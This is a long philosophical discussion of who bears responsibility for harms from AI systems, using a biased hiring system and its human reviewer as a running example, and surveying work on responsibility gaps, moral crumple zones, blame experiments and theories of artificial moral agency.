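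Consent does affect who bears a loss and who may complain about it. A patient who agrees to an operation, knowing that it sometimes damages a nerve, gives up a complaint against a careful surgeon if the nerve is damaged, but he hasn't done anything wrong by agreeing. The captain may likewise owe the victims an explanation, and may have to resign, even if she trained and supervised her officers well. Champagne and Tonkens call hers a role responsibility, and a role can bring duties of this kind.

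They could reply that the commander's punishment is enough, since the law sometimes imposes liability without fault. The victims could then pursue someone, but they would still have nobody to blame. It would also be a strange use of such liability, which normally covers minor offences that carry little stigma, whereas punishing someone for a massacre condemns her for it.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, call the blank check a form of scapegoating. They add that it does not fit the owner of a self-driving car, who holds no high office and gets no prestige in return for signing. Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, explains that the "moral gambit" of Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard would allow autonomous weapons only if a human being accepts responsibility for certain of their actions beforehand. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke make a different objection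 to this proposal. A tourist who knows she might be mugged on holiday, but takes due care and goes anyway, isn't responsible for the mugging. The example is not quite parallel, because the tourist risks harm to herself, whereas a commander imposes a risk on others. However, a driver with epilepsy also imposes a risk on others, and whether he is to blame depends on whether he should have taken that risk.

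Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke's solution starts from the idea that people have a right to act freely in society only if they can respect the same right in others and face blame or punishment if they don't. A machine can't do this, so it doesn't have that right. It acts on a right that the user lends it, so the user is responsible for its actions even before it takes any. This explains well why a company cannot treat its software as an independent party. It is less clear why a user who lent the right carefully should deserve blame, rather than merely having to pay, when something unforeseeable goes wrong. The objection about the tourist seems to apply here too.

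### Whether an employee's consent is free

Champagne and Tonkens require the signer's consent to be informed and unforced. They say that if someone forces her to sign, she is not liable, and the person who forced her is arguably responsible instead.

Herbert's contract does badly by this standard. He has a mortgage, the company presents the clause to all its managers on the same afternoon, and anyone who refuses has to find another job. This is less pressure than a gun to the head, and many binding agreements involve as much. But nobody has told him how often the system errs or which applicants it misjudges, so he also has very little idea what he is agreeing to or how much the clause could harm him.

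A manager in a better position might consent freely. Suppose she has two other job offers, reads an independent audit of the software and negotiates a higher salary in return for signing. The company could then fairly hold her to the agreement and make her pay part of the compensation. But April would have no more reason to resent her than to resent Herbert. Free consent makes it fairer to impose a burden on someone, but it does not put that person at fault, and blame requires fault.

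The commander, unlike Herbert, also decides whether to deploy the robots. If she doubts that they will behave properly, she can refuse to use them, and the threat of punishment gives her a reason to do so. In Herbert's company, the executive who bought the software has this power. Applied to hiring, the proposal therefore supports getting the executive's signature. If the company gets Herbert's instead, the incentive is lost, because the executive could withdraw the system but no longer has to worry about the consequences of using it.

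Perhaps Herbert could decide case by case. Champagne and Tonkens suggest that frontline soldiers might formally record whether they are willing to use the robots and to accept partial responsibility for them. Herbert could likewise write beside April's name: "I followed the ranking, but I can't vouch for it." This would make his consent more meaningful. But the more freedom he has to refuse responsibility, the more often nobody will have accepted it. If the company removes that freedom, someone will always have accepted responsibility, but Herbert's acceptance will be little evidence of what he was willing to take on. The note would still be valuable, because it would show the company which rankings its own manager didn't trust.

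### Taking on a duty to answer

It is easier to see how someone could take on a duty to answer for a harm. Kiener already thinks many people are answerable for harm from AI without being at fault, like the lorry driver who runs over a child. In a later book, Kiener (2025) argues that "taking responsibility" could be a normative power, which is the ability to change people's rights or duties by communicating the intention to do so. For example, someone who says "I promise to drive you to the airport" acquires a duty to drive, and someone who says "You may borrow my bicycle" gives permission.

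A promise gives the other person some authority. Someone who has been promised a lift to the airport can insist on it or let the driver off. Suppose Herbert telephones April after the bias comes to light and tells her what he knows. If he is only being kind, he can stop whenever the conversation becomes uncomfortable. But if he has undertaken to answer for the rejection, April can ring him again, demand that he find out more, or tell him she has heard enough. She then has a say in what happens next, which she didn't have when the system ranked her.

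Not just anyone can take responsibility for a harm. If a stranger in another city declared himself answerable for April's rejection, she might find it absurd or even insulting. David Enoch thinks that a person can take responsibility only for what lies in the "penumbra" of her agency. On his view, the lorry driver's penumbra includes the child's death but not the movements of the planets. For harm from AI, the person must plausibly have been involved in developing or using the system. Herbert was close to the outcome, while the vendor's engineers were further away but contributed more to it, so April might want to hear from both.

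Herbert may owe April an explanation even if he never undertook to give one, because she badly needs it and he can easily provide it. But a promise can matter even where a duty already exists. Someone whose friend helped them move last year probably ought to help when that friend moves, and promising to arrive at nine on Saturday with a van makes the duty more definite and harder to escape. If Herbert has promised to explain, April also knows whom to call, which helps when a dozen people were involved in the decision and each could plausibly leave the explaining to someone else.

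The undertaking would burden Herbert, and he may prefer not to make it. A company could solve this by making it part of the job. That would be fairer than the blame clause, because the burden is lighter and because asking someone to explain himself doesn't condemn him. But Herbert can't keep a promise to explain April's rank if he never learns why the system ranked her low, so the company would also need to give him access to the vendor's records and time to examine them.

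### Moral entanglement

Taking responsibility may not be optional for some people. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) describes a family dinner at which a child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin's lap. Everyone expects the child's parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up, even though they didn't pour the gravy and may have done nothing wrong. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand something about being parents.

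In what Goetze calls vicarious responsibility, one person is in some sense responsible for what another does. For example, someone may apologise for a bigoted relative's remarks at a party. Goetze argues that computing professionals stand in a comparable relation to the autonomous systems they develop. Perhaps no human being is to blame for the harm such a system causes, but its developers must still take responsibility for that harm because of the special connection between their agency and the system, which Goetze calls "moral entanglement" in the article's subtitle.

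This duty does not depend on anyone's signature. Goetze objects that other responses to the responsibility gap, such as legal liability and professional codes, are workarounds that seem arbitrary because they impose new rules from above. Vicarious responsibility, by contrast, is already a familiar, if vague, part of ordinary morality. It may also explain when developers can accept credit for the good their systems do. Otherwise, a vendor might accept credit when its software finds an excellent manager but cite unpredictability to avoid blame when it rejects April.

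The example of the parents is persuasive, but it leaves open how far such a duty extends. The child has two parents, who live with her, have authority over her and will see the cousin again. Two hundred people may have worked on April's ranking system, including someone who only fixed how it displays dates. It would be odd to expect that person to apologize. An apology seems more natural from whoever designed or approved the scoring, or from the vendor as a whole.

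Goetze focuses on computing professionals, but the comparison may also apply to Herbert. His name is on the letter, and if he learned of the bias and merely disapproved, as a newspaper reader might, April could reasonably find him callous. He ought at least to contact her, tell her what he knows and press the company to look at her application again, though none of this implies that he was to blame.

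### Decisions that someone has to own

In the cases so far, something has gone wrong before anyone has to take responsibility. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that a moral agent needs to take responsibility for some decisions even when they are correct. Suppose a court's software recommends a life sentence, and every experienced judge would agree with it. Susienka thinks the defendant still suffers an injustice if no human being makes the decision and feels its weight.

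Susienka bases this on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which people are owed as human moral agents. As she applies the idea, someone who is about to lose his liberty deserves a decision-maker who sees him as an equal and understands what the sentence will mean for his life. Software can produce a recommendation but cannot endorse it or take responsibility for applying it to him. The decision-maker's role also matters, because a doctor has duties to her own patients and a judge to the defendants in her courtroom. Both neglect these duties if they merely report an output.

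Susienka also thinks handing over such decisions harms the people who hand them over. A judge who passes on a machine's results has less occasion to wonder whether the law is too harsh than one who has to confront each sentence. She draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracy depends on citizens having a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. She fears people will lose this sense if they leave more and more decisions to machines.

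Part of her case is that software judges someone by his postcode or by what happened to similar people, and that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". This is too strong. A doctor who advises a patient against an operation because most people of his age and condition die from it is also reasoning about similar people, and he would be foolish to ignore her. The doctor's advice respects him as an individual if she also finds out what is unusual about him and what he wants from the years he has left, which she could do with or without software.

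A human signature does not guarantee recognition either. Suppose two judges impose the same sentence on the software's advice. One has read the file, listened to the defendant and asked herself whether she could defend the sentence to him. The other quickly approves it without doing any of this. On Susienka's account, only the first judge has borne the weight of the decision. Susienka is sceptical of the compromise in which software decides and a person may override it, partly because people have psychological and institutional reasons to go along with the result.

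Susienka's argument has to be weighed against accuracy. In the constructed example of 1,000 cases, Herbert made 250 errors on his own and the system made 100. If those had been prison sentences, insisting on a human decision would have meant 150 more mistaken sentences, and it would be hard to tell those defendants that the court had recognised their dignity. Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be best overall, and that people who have suffered from biased judges may prefer it. She wants the public to decide which decisions need protection, and suggests that they probably concern liberty, health and relationships.

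April's application is not obviously among them. A management post matters a great deal to her, but missing out on it isn't like losing her liberty, and Herbert owes her less than a doctor owes a patient. Even if he owns the decision, he isn't necessarily to blame for a hidden bias. Forged evidence can deceive a judge who agonises over a sentence, and she then has an excuse that the judge on the telephone may lack.

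### What people feel when they have no choice

If owning a decision is valuable, a company might look for reviewers who feel responsible. The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues shows that this feeling can depend strongly on what is on the screen. Each of the 274 participants watched ten short films in which an autonomous delivery drone got into trouble, for example because of bad weather. The film then stopped, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. Some participants could select any of the six actions, while others could select only four, two or one, because a simulated AI system had greyed out the rest as unsafe.

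In each of the first nine rounds, one of the actions still available was correct. In the tenth, the drone crashed no matter what the participant did. Participants then rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

People with one selectable action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six (rank-based test across the groups, H = 98.87, p < .001). They also thought they had done less to cause the crash and said they knew less about it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two options and people with six. Having only one option also made people faster and more accurate, as one would expect when the system had already found the right answer. People with two or four options were not significantly more accurate than those with six.

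The findings about the AI system are less clear. According to the abstract, participants' judgements about the responsibility of the AI and its developer did not change between conditions. But the results section reports a significant difference for the AI system, both overall (H = 11.35, p < .01) and between the groups with one option and six (p < .02). It reports no significant difference for the developer. The results therefore support the conclusion that people with one option felt less responsible themselves, but not that their judgement of the AI's responsibility stayed the same.

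Faas and colleagues conclude that a designer can remove bad options without reducing felt responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. The final round raises a difficulty for this conclusion, because every action led to a crash. Participants with six options were no more able to save the drone than participants with one, but they still felt more responsible, presumably because they didn't know this. Their feeling of responsibility followed the choice they seemed to have, so a pseudo-choice could produce it just as well as a meaningful one.

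Felt responsibility is unreliable in other ways too. The lorry driver may feel guilty for the rest of his life although he was driving carefully, while a racist in a personnel department may feel no guilt. The statement that participants rated is also ambiguous, since someone might agree that she "was responsible" for a crash and mean only that she pressed the last button. No real drone was at risk, so it is hard to say how an experienced operator would feel after a real accident.

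Feeling responsible can still be useful, since a reviewer who feels responsible may read more carefully and complain sooner when the software behaves oddly. Faas and colleagues also worry about how participants divided responsibility between themselves, the developer and the AI. People who think of the system as a moral agent may assume it has already taken moral considerations into account. If Herbert believed this about the ranking, he might not ask whether it was fair to April.

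### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame despite having had only limited control over what happened. The term comes from the front of a car, which is built to crumple in a crash so that the people inside don't absorb the impact. A moral crumple zone instead protects the machine, and the company behind it, at a person's expense.

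One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel made it appear closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The commission that investigated agreed that the operators' actions had made the accident serious, but it traced those actions to poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room.

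The operators did make mistakes, so people in a moral crumple zone can be partly at fault. The complaint is that they get more blame than they deserve, while people with more control over the conditions get less. A reviewer who ignores a clear warning because he wants to get home can't make that complaint. April would be right to blame him, though others may also deserve blame.

Reviewers are especially exposed because companies put them where blame is likely to fall. As Susienka notes, Karen Yeung warned in a 2019 report for the Council of Europe that people in the loop may become "largely totemic humans whose central role becomes soaking up fault". April has a letter with Herbert's name on it. She has probably never heard of the vendor, and the executive who bought the software has no reason to contact her. If Herbert's contract also contains the blame clause, the company has deliberately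 made him the crumple zone.

### How observers divide the blame

Experiments suggest that this worry is realistic, though observers do blame machines too. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had two drivers, one mainly driving and the other able to intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

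The system misjudges April and Herbert fails to correct it, so both go wrong, at least if he should have noticed something. If people react as they did to the cars, they will pay too little attention to the system's fault because a human is also at fault. Awad and colleagues concluded that if safety standards for cars emerge only from jury verdicts, the public may under-react to defective automation, so legislators may have to set the standards.

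*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima et al., 2021) reports two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 participants, that asked about eight notions of responsibility. Participants assigned similar causal responsibility and similar blame to AI systems and to people who performed the same task. But they assigned more responsibility to the people in the senses that concern present and future duties. They expected both AI systems and people to justify their decisions, whether the AI or person advised or made the decision.

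The results of the two studies are compatible. Lima and colleagues compared an AI and a human doing the same task, while Awad and colleagues found a shift in blame when a human and a machine had both erred in the same accident. A reviewer is usually in the second situation, so the car study is probably the better guide to how people would treat him. It is also hard to know what participants mean when they "blame" a program. They may resent it or only think it was defective.

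How much people blame a reviewer for a mistake depends partly on whether he agreed with the machine. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 American adults to judge a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. When an AI system had also missed the bleed, about half of the participants sided with the patient. When the AI had found it, about 73% did. For the cancer, the figures were roughly 64% and 79%. Participants tended to side with the patient less often when they were told the AI's error rate.

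Some of this difference is reasonable, because a radiologist who has seen a warning has more reason to look again. But the participants knew that the patient had a bleed, and a radiologist who rejects a warning has to decide without knowing that. If the system raises many false alarms, she may be right to reject most of its warnings, but rejecting a correct one looks negligent in hindsight.

A reviewer who anticipates such reactions has a selfish reason to agree with the software. Suppose that Herbert faces the same chances as the radiologist with the brain bleed, so that people will side against him in 50% of his mistakes if he agreed with the system, and in 73% if he overrode it. He thinks it 55% likely that he is right about April and the system is wrong. Deferring therefore has a 55% chance of being a mistake, and about a 28% chance of being a mistake for which people side against him.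 Overriding has only a 45% chance of being a mistake, but about a 33% chance of being one for which people side against him. He should override the system for April's sake, even though deferring is safer for him. Overriding becomes safer for him only when he is more than about 59% sure that he is right.

The pressure to defer is probably stronger in hiring. If Herbert appoints April against the system's advice and she does badly, everyone will see it and the ranking will be on file, but if he wrongly rejects her, the company will probably never know. The mock verdicts came from people who read short descriptions, without a judge's instructions or discussion with other jurors, so the exact figures may not carry over to a real dispute. The incentive is still troubling, because a company that keeps Herbert to catch the system's errors may be making it risky for him to correct them.

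The company could reduce the risk by promising in its contract to answer for any override that Herbert made in good faith and explained at the time, instead of asking him to accept responsibility for every rejection. He would still be to blame if he was careless or prejudiced, because his employer's promise can't remove a fault, just as his own signature can't create one. But he could put April back on the list without first working out how the decision would look in court.

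## What makes something a moral agent

In research on bail decisions, participants blamed AI systems about as much as they blamed humans who did the same job. If they meant this literally, they were treating software as a moral agent. April might likewise resent the ranking system itself, rather than Herbert or the vendor. Whether that could ever make sense depends on what makes something a moral agent, which philosophers disagree about.

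Their accounts are easier to compare using three candidates for moral agency. The first is Herbert. The second is a scoring sheet that adds two points for each year of an applicant's experience and five for a degree, and subtracts three for a gap in employment. The third is the company's hiring agent, built around a large language model, which is a program that learned to produce text from an enormous amount of existing text. The hiring agent reads April's application, writes to her referees, compares her with the other applicants and drafts a rejection. If someone asks for its reasons, it answers in fluent paragraphs.

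### Acting on one's own beliefs and desires

Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, identifies three features of moral agents in the usual philosophical conception. They can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong, others expect them to keep to moral standards, and they are responsible for what they do. The expectation is a demand rather than a prediction, since people think Herbert ought to treat applicants fairly even if they believe he won't.

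Deborah Johnson defended a more exact version of this standard view in *Computer systems* (2006). She counted five conditions for moral agency, but Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, set them out as four:

1. The being causes a physical event with its body.
2. It has an internal state, consisting of its own desires, beliefs and other intentional states, that amounts to a reason to act.
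3. This internal state directly causes the event.
4. The event has an effect of moral importance.

An intentional state is a mental state about something, as Herbert's belief that April ranked low is about April. He also believes that the system is reliable, and he wants to appoint a good manager. Together these states give him a reason to click "reject" and cause him to do it. The fourth condition only ensures that he exercises his moral agency on this occasion, since he is still a moral agent when he is asleep.

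The standard view is attractive mainly because it explains the difference between what someone does and what merely happens. If Herbert sneezes and his elbow hits the "reject" key, his beliefs and desires do not explain April's rejection, and asking for his reasons would be pointless. If he rejects her deliberately, she can ask for his reasons and try to change his mind. Brey points out that nobody can do this with a speed bump. People can build, alter or remove it, but they can't persuade it, and calling both Herbert and the speed bump agents would hide this difference.

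Johnson thinks that computer systems have no mental states, and that even if they could be described as having some, they would lack "intendings to act", which arise from an agent's freedom. The scoring sheet fails her test. The hiring agent is a harder case, because something inside it registers that April has worked abroad and affects what it does next. Whether this counts as a belief depends on what beliefs are. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, notes that on some leading theories, to have a belief is to behave in the right patterns, or to have an internal state with the right causes and effects. A machine could in principle meet either requirement.

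Johnson's appeal to freedom is more vulnerable. She wrote that human behaviour has a "mysterious", non-deterministic side, and that morality would be incoherent without it. Behdadi and Munthe observe that this exposes her account to all the usual objections in the free will debate. If earlier causes determine everything Herbert does, then on her account he is no more a moral agent than the software is. And if the absence of such causes were enough for freedom, an engineer could make the hiring agent free by adding a random number generator. Johnson needs to identify a kind of freedom that Herbert has and the machine lacks, and calling it mysterious doesn't do that.

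### Whether a designed thing can act for itself

Johnson also argued from the origin of computer systems, which will always be products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions, however independently they come to behave. They are directed at things in the world, as a telephone is directed at voices, but only because designers made them so. In a reprint of the article, *Computer Systems* (2011), she describes them as moral entities "but not, alone, moral agents".

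Brey explains the underlying idea with John Searle's term "derived intentionality". A speed bump and a pothole can both slow cars down, but only the speed bump is there for that purpose. The designers and traffic controllers intend cars to slow down, and the speed bump serves that intention without having one of its own.

In 2004, two years before Johnson's article, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders pointed out that software seldom reflects anyone's clear intention. Teams write it, managers interfere, and much of it is made up of bought-in components of uncertain quality. Some programs write other programs, and some change as they run. Thomas Powers argued that parents give a child her genes and much of her upbringing, so if having a design from outside ruled out agency, it would seem to rule out human agency too.

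The comparison with parents is a good objection to the claim about origins. Suppose a couple bring up their daughter to care about the sick, and she becomes a doctor. Her desire to heal people is still her own, even though her parents deliberately gave it to her. The speed bump isn't an agent because it has no beliefs or desires, and it would still have none if it had formed naturally.

Floridi and Sanders's point is weaker than it looks, because when designers did not intend a result, the machine may not have intended it either. The bias against April fits their point well, since nobody at the vendor wanted the system to mark down Black women, but that doesn't show that the system intended to. If a stone step wears unevenly and people trip on it, neither the mason nor the step meant them to fall. The argument from design fails to show that a made thing could never be an agent, but that failure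 is no reason to think that the hiring agent is one.

Frances Grodzinsky and colleagues think a designer remains responsible for a program even if it has changed so much that nobody can find the designer's intentions in it, because the initial constraints shaped how it changed. This seems right when the designer could have foreseen the danger. The designer's responsibility doesn't settle whether the program is also an agent, since two people can both be to blame for the same harm.

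### Agency without a mind

In their 2004 article, Floridi and Sanders also proposed an account of moral agency that does without mental states. They argued that what counts as a moral agent depends on the "level of abstraction" at which one describes things. A buyer may describe a car by its price, speed and comfort, and a mechanic by its parts. If one describes moral agents in as much detail as adult human beings, only adult human beings will qualify. At a more abstract level, Floridi and Sanders found three conditions:

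1. *Interactivity*: the thing and its environment act on each other.
2. *Independence*: it can change itself and how it interacts without an immediate outside influence. (Floridi and Sanders called this "autonomy".)
3. *Adaptability*: it can change how it does this in the light of its interactions.

Philosophers call this the functionalist view of moral agency. Its best support is how people recognise agents in ordinary life. April can't look into Herbert's mind, so she treats him as an agent because of what he says and does. If people only ever recognise agents by their observable behaviour, Floridi and Sanders see no need for a concept of agency that requires something unobservable.

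This moves too quickly from evidence of moral agency to moral agency itself. A doctor may diagnose measles from a rash, but the rash is only a sign of the disease. Behdadi and Munthe describe a more cautious position, which Linda Johansson took in 2010. On this view, moral agency may require beliefs, desires and perhaps consciousness, but people can detect these only through behaviour, so they should treat anything that shows the usual signs *as if* it had them. This preserves everyday practice without redefining moral agency.

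Critics of the functionalist view mainly object that it counts far too many things as moral agents. Matthias's elevator responds to passengers, repositions itself when nobody has called it and learns from the resulting waiting times. If it strands someone who is having a heart attack, it does serious harm. It seems to meet Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency, even though it cannot consider what it owes its passengers.

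The conditions also classify recruitment software oddly. A ranking system that keeps learning from each appointment can satisfy the third condition. If the vendor switches the learning off, the system has the same bias but no longer adapts, so it no longer counts as a moral agent. It is hard to believe that April's moral relation to the software depends on that setting.

Floridi and Sanders accept part of this criticism. They don't want anyone to blame such systems, which lack a "psychological component", but they call the systems sources of evil and suggest modifying or reprogramming them. Investigators could then sometimes stop looking for a responsible human. Brey replies that moral agency has always been strongly connected with responsibility, and that something that lacks responsibility needs another name, such as "quasi-moral agent". His suggestion has a practical advantage, because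 a company that can report a program as the source of the evil may stop investigating before anyone asks whether the vendor tested for bias.

In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, Sullins (2006) sets a higher bar. He holds that a robot need not be a person to be a moral agent. But he requires, among other things, that it be significantly independent of its programmers and operators, and that one can explain its behaviour only by ascribing to it some disposition or "intention" to do good or harm. The elevator fails the second requirement because an engineer can explain everything it does as a way to shorten waiting times.

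### The abilities an agent needs

Capacity accounts define moral agents by what they must be able to do. In *Moral Agency*, Nailer (2022) describes a pattern these accounts share, in which a moral agent has certain abilities, the abilities make certain actions possible, and those actions justify certain responses. Philosophers who require different abilities often have different responses in mind. For example, it may be reasonable to think badly of someone simply because she acted from ill will, but to demand that she justify herself, we have to assume she can consider reasons and explain them.

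Nailer therefore distinguishes two levels. Basic moral agency requires the ability to have desires about other people's mental states. On his view, every desire about someone else's welfare, autonomy or fair treatment involves such a desire. Flexible moral agency also requires beliefs about which actions are desirable, so that the agent can guide its behaviour by moral reasons, justify it and improve it. Herbert is a flexible agent because he can want April to have a fair chance, see that this requires him to read her file, and resolve to do better next time.

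Semler lists four abilities that moral agency likely requires: acting intentionally, having moral concepts (such as wrongness, pain and equality), responding to moral reasons, and understanding why those reasons matter.

Responding to moral reasons involves several steps. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a quick route home and injure a bystander, or take a slower one and hurt nobody. He has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, treat it as a reason against the quick route, and be able to change his plans because of it. Someone could manage one step without another. For example, a man might know that causing pain is wrong but be so bad at reading faces that he seldom notices when he has hurt someone.

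Moral understanding requires more than applying rules correctly. A clerk with an excellent rulebook could notice every relevant fact and give each the prescribed weight without knowing why the rules are as they are. Semler describes what the clerk lacks using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong, give one in her own words, and work out the verdict from the reason or the reason from the verdict. She can also do this in similar but not identical cases.

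Suppose Herbert learns that it was wrong to mark April down for her postcode because the postcode stood in for her race. If he understands this, he should be able to see what may be wrong with the scoring sheet, which takes off three points for a gap in employment. Many women have such gaps because they have looked after children, so the deduction may penalise them for being mothers. A clerk who had only memorised the rule "ignore postcodes" would miss this.

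Capacity accounts have the advantage of treating candidates with the same abilities alike, whatever they are made of, and of explaining why a missing ability can exempt someone from blame. But defenders of each account need to justify its list of abilities. Nailer's basic level may include very young children, which many people will find too generous. At the other extreme, Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor ask for an integrated and "richly embodied" grasp of moral life, and Semler doubts whether most human beings have one. Following Nailer's pattern, we could choose between such lists by deciding what sort of response is at issue. April may think badly of Herbert, demand an explanation from him or expect him to feel remorse, and he needs different abilities for each.

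### Whether a moral agent has to feel anything

Many philosophers would add consciousness to the list. They usually mean phenomenal consciousness, which a being has if there is something it is like to be that being. Herbert feels something when he has toothache, while the scoring sheet presumably feels nothing when it deducts three points. Access consciousness means having information available for reasoning, memory and action. Semler agrees that a moral agent needs access consciousness, but denies that it has to feel anything.

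Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that a moral agent must be able to feel. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no inner experience. Véliz describes algorithms as a kind of functional moral zombie, because they may do some of what moral agents do without feeling anything. On her view, a being must value something to act for moral reasons, and it can't value anything unless it can feel. Semler quotes her as saying that an agent must "feel the pull" of the reasons that move it.

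The view is plausible because feeling seems to explain why moral reasons matter to anyone. Someone who has been in pain knows what is bad about it in a way that no description could teach. Véliz thinks that some sense of pleasure and pain is enough, because it lets people understand even the kinds of pain that they might cause but have never felt.

Semler argues that each of the four abilities could exist without experience. Intentional action requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and these often have no particular feel. For example, a woman may feel nothing in particular when she believes that Switzerland is a country or wants a marker pen to write on a whiteboard.

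Moral concepts look more difficult, since pain is one of them, but people also think about pain in the third person, when someone else is in pain. A being that had never felt pain could still know that people try to avoid it, that it affects how they behave and that causing it is usually wrong. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno compared such a being to a blind woman with a device that identifies colours, who would miss some of the connections between colours and moods. Semler replies that she can learn that blue makes people calm, and even why, so it would be odd to say that she has no concept of blue.

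People often recognise and act on moral reasons without much emotion, and sometimes against the emotion they have. Someone grading a friend's exam, for example, may have to ignore a strong feeling to be fair. Semler thinks that if it turned out that no feelings had influenced a woman's long series of careful moral decisions, nobody would conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

Understanding is the hardest of the four for Semler. She argues that people regularly understand the moral importance of experiences they have not had. A man can know why harassment at work is wrong without having suffered it, and most people can see why it is wrong to hurt an octopus although they can't imagine being one. But she admits that everyone in these examples has had some experience. Véliz can reply that people extend what they know of their own suffering to the octopus, which a being that had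 never felt anything could not do.

Semler responds by imagining a zombie that has injured someone. It knows that it did wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim. It lacks only the knowledge of what an injury feels like. She asks why this should make it less responsible, and concludes that those who think moral agency requires consciousness must explain what feeling contributes, though she doesn't claim to have proved that they can't.

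Semler has shown that feeling isn't needed for much of what moral agents do. If a zombie in Herbert's job noticed that April's rank was unfair and kept her on the list for that reason, it would be strange to say that it hadn't acted for a moral reason merely because it felt nothing. However, Semler's example assumes that the zombie wants its victim to be better off, and Véliz asks whether a being to which nothing matters could want anything in that sense. Semler can answer that a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, as many philosophers think. Véliz would reply that a chess program has something like that too, but doesn't care whether it wins.

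Feeling seems to matter more for accountability than for action. April wants Herbert to regret what happened. The zombie could pay her compensation but could not feel remorse. Semler concedes that her conclusion conflicts with theories that give emotions a central place, such as Strawson's and Shoemaker's.

### Taking part in blame and reply

A practice-based view starts from the ways people hold each other responsible and defines a moral agent as whoever can fittingly take part in them. Strawson's remarks on resentment already suggest this view, since resentment is fitting toward the man who served the nut cake but not toward the infant. The view could explain why moral agency requires the abilities on the list, since an agent needs whatever abilities it takes to receive blame and reply to it.

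One might expect such a view to exclude machines. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that it lets some of them in. Her argument starts from what blame and praise actually do:

1. To be a responsible agent is to be able to meet the demands that these practices make.
2. People can't see each other's reasons, so they mostly respond to behaviour.
3. Blame hurts and praise pleases, so both train people to behave well, whatever their motives.
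4. The practices therefore demand only reliable conformity to moral norms.
5. A robot that could reliably conform to the norms of its role would be a responsible agent.

Suppose a man promises to help a friend move but stays in a bar to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment may make him more punctual next time. But the promise had already given him a reason to leave the bar, and the resentment adds a different reason, that he doesn't want to feel bad again. Gogoshin concludes that blame directly affects conduct and at best indirectly affects a person's grasp of moral reasons. She thinks people have a higher form of agency, "moral autonomy", when they act well because they see why they should, but that blame and praise don't require it.

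Gogoshin's second step underestimates what people find out about each other's reasons. April would react very differently if she learned that Herbert had rejected her out of contempt rather than because of a misleading ranking, even though he would have clicked the same button. Gogoshin replies that people investigate motives mainly after someone has done wrong, and that what they are told is unreliable. Even so, their blame often depends on what they learn, and a practice of blaming can be sensitive to motives even if people aren't very good at discovering them.

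Her conclusion also has an awkward consequence for adults who consistently break moral norms. She holds that they lack the capacity to follow those norms, even though others treat them as responsible. If so, a manager who rejected one Black applicant would be responsible for it, while one who had rejected every Black applicant for 20 years might not be. It is more natural to say that the second manager could have behaved better but never chose to.

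In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) also looks for ways people could hold artificial systems responsible. Gogoshin explains that Tigard relies on Shoemaker's distinction between attributability, answerability and accountability. A system might be responsible in one of these senses but not the others. The hiring agent can respond when April asks for its reasons, so it comes closer to being answerable than the scoring sheet does. But it may not show her the kind of regard that could make it accountable.

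The main difficulty for both proposals is what happens after April complains. According to Coleen Macnamara, a blamed person must be able to take up the blame by feeling guilty and expressing that guilt by making amends. Gogoshin accepts that robots cannot feel guilt and that blaming them could create a "blame vacuum". She suggests that designers could build robots that learn from people's disapproval, and that institutions could compensate victims, as she thinks they should when human wrongdoers cannot respond properly.

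This difficulty is easy to see in a language model, which can apologise eloquently. Suppose April tells the hiring agent that it treated her unfairly, and it replies that she is right and it is deeply sorry. An applicant it rejected for forging his degree then makes the same complaint and gets the same apology. April would rightly feel that nobody had apologised to her. She might take the apology more seriously if the agent had first checked her complaint, rejected the forger's, and changed how it treated the next applicant. That would be more like an exchange of blame and reply, although April could still want remorse and not get it.

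### Asking which practices should include machines

Behdadi and Munthe think that philosophers should stop arguing about the conditions for moral agency. In their view, participants in this debate often use the same name for different concepts, so they disagree less than they seem to. The debate also does little to help people decide how to use machines. Behdadi and Munthe recommend asking how far artificial entities should take part in human practices that normally assume moral agency, such as assigning responsibility, and giving ethical reasons for the answer.

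People already adjust such practices gradually. As a child grows up, her parents expect more explanations and better behaviour from her. Behdadi and Munthe suggest this as a model for very advanced machines. For simpler ones, they mention Sullins's comparison with dogs that people breed and train for particular tasks. Anyone deciding what role to give a machine would consider how valuable its work is, what harm it might do and how it would change the way people treat each other.

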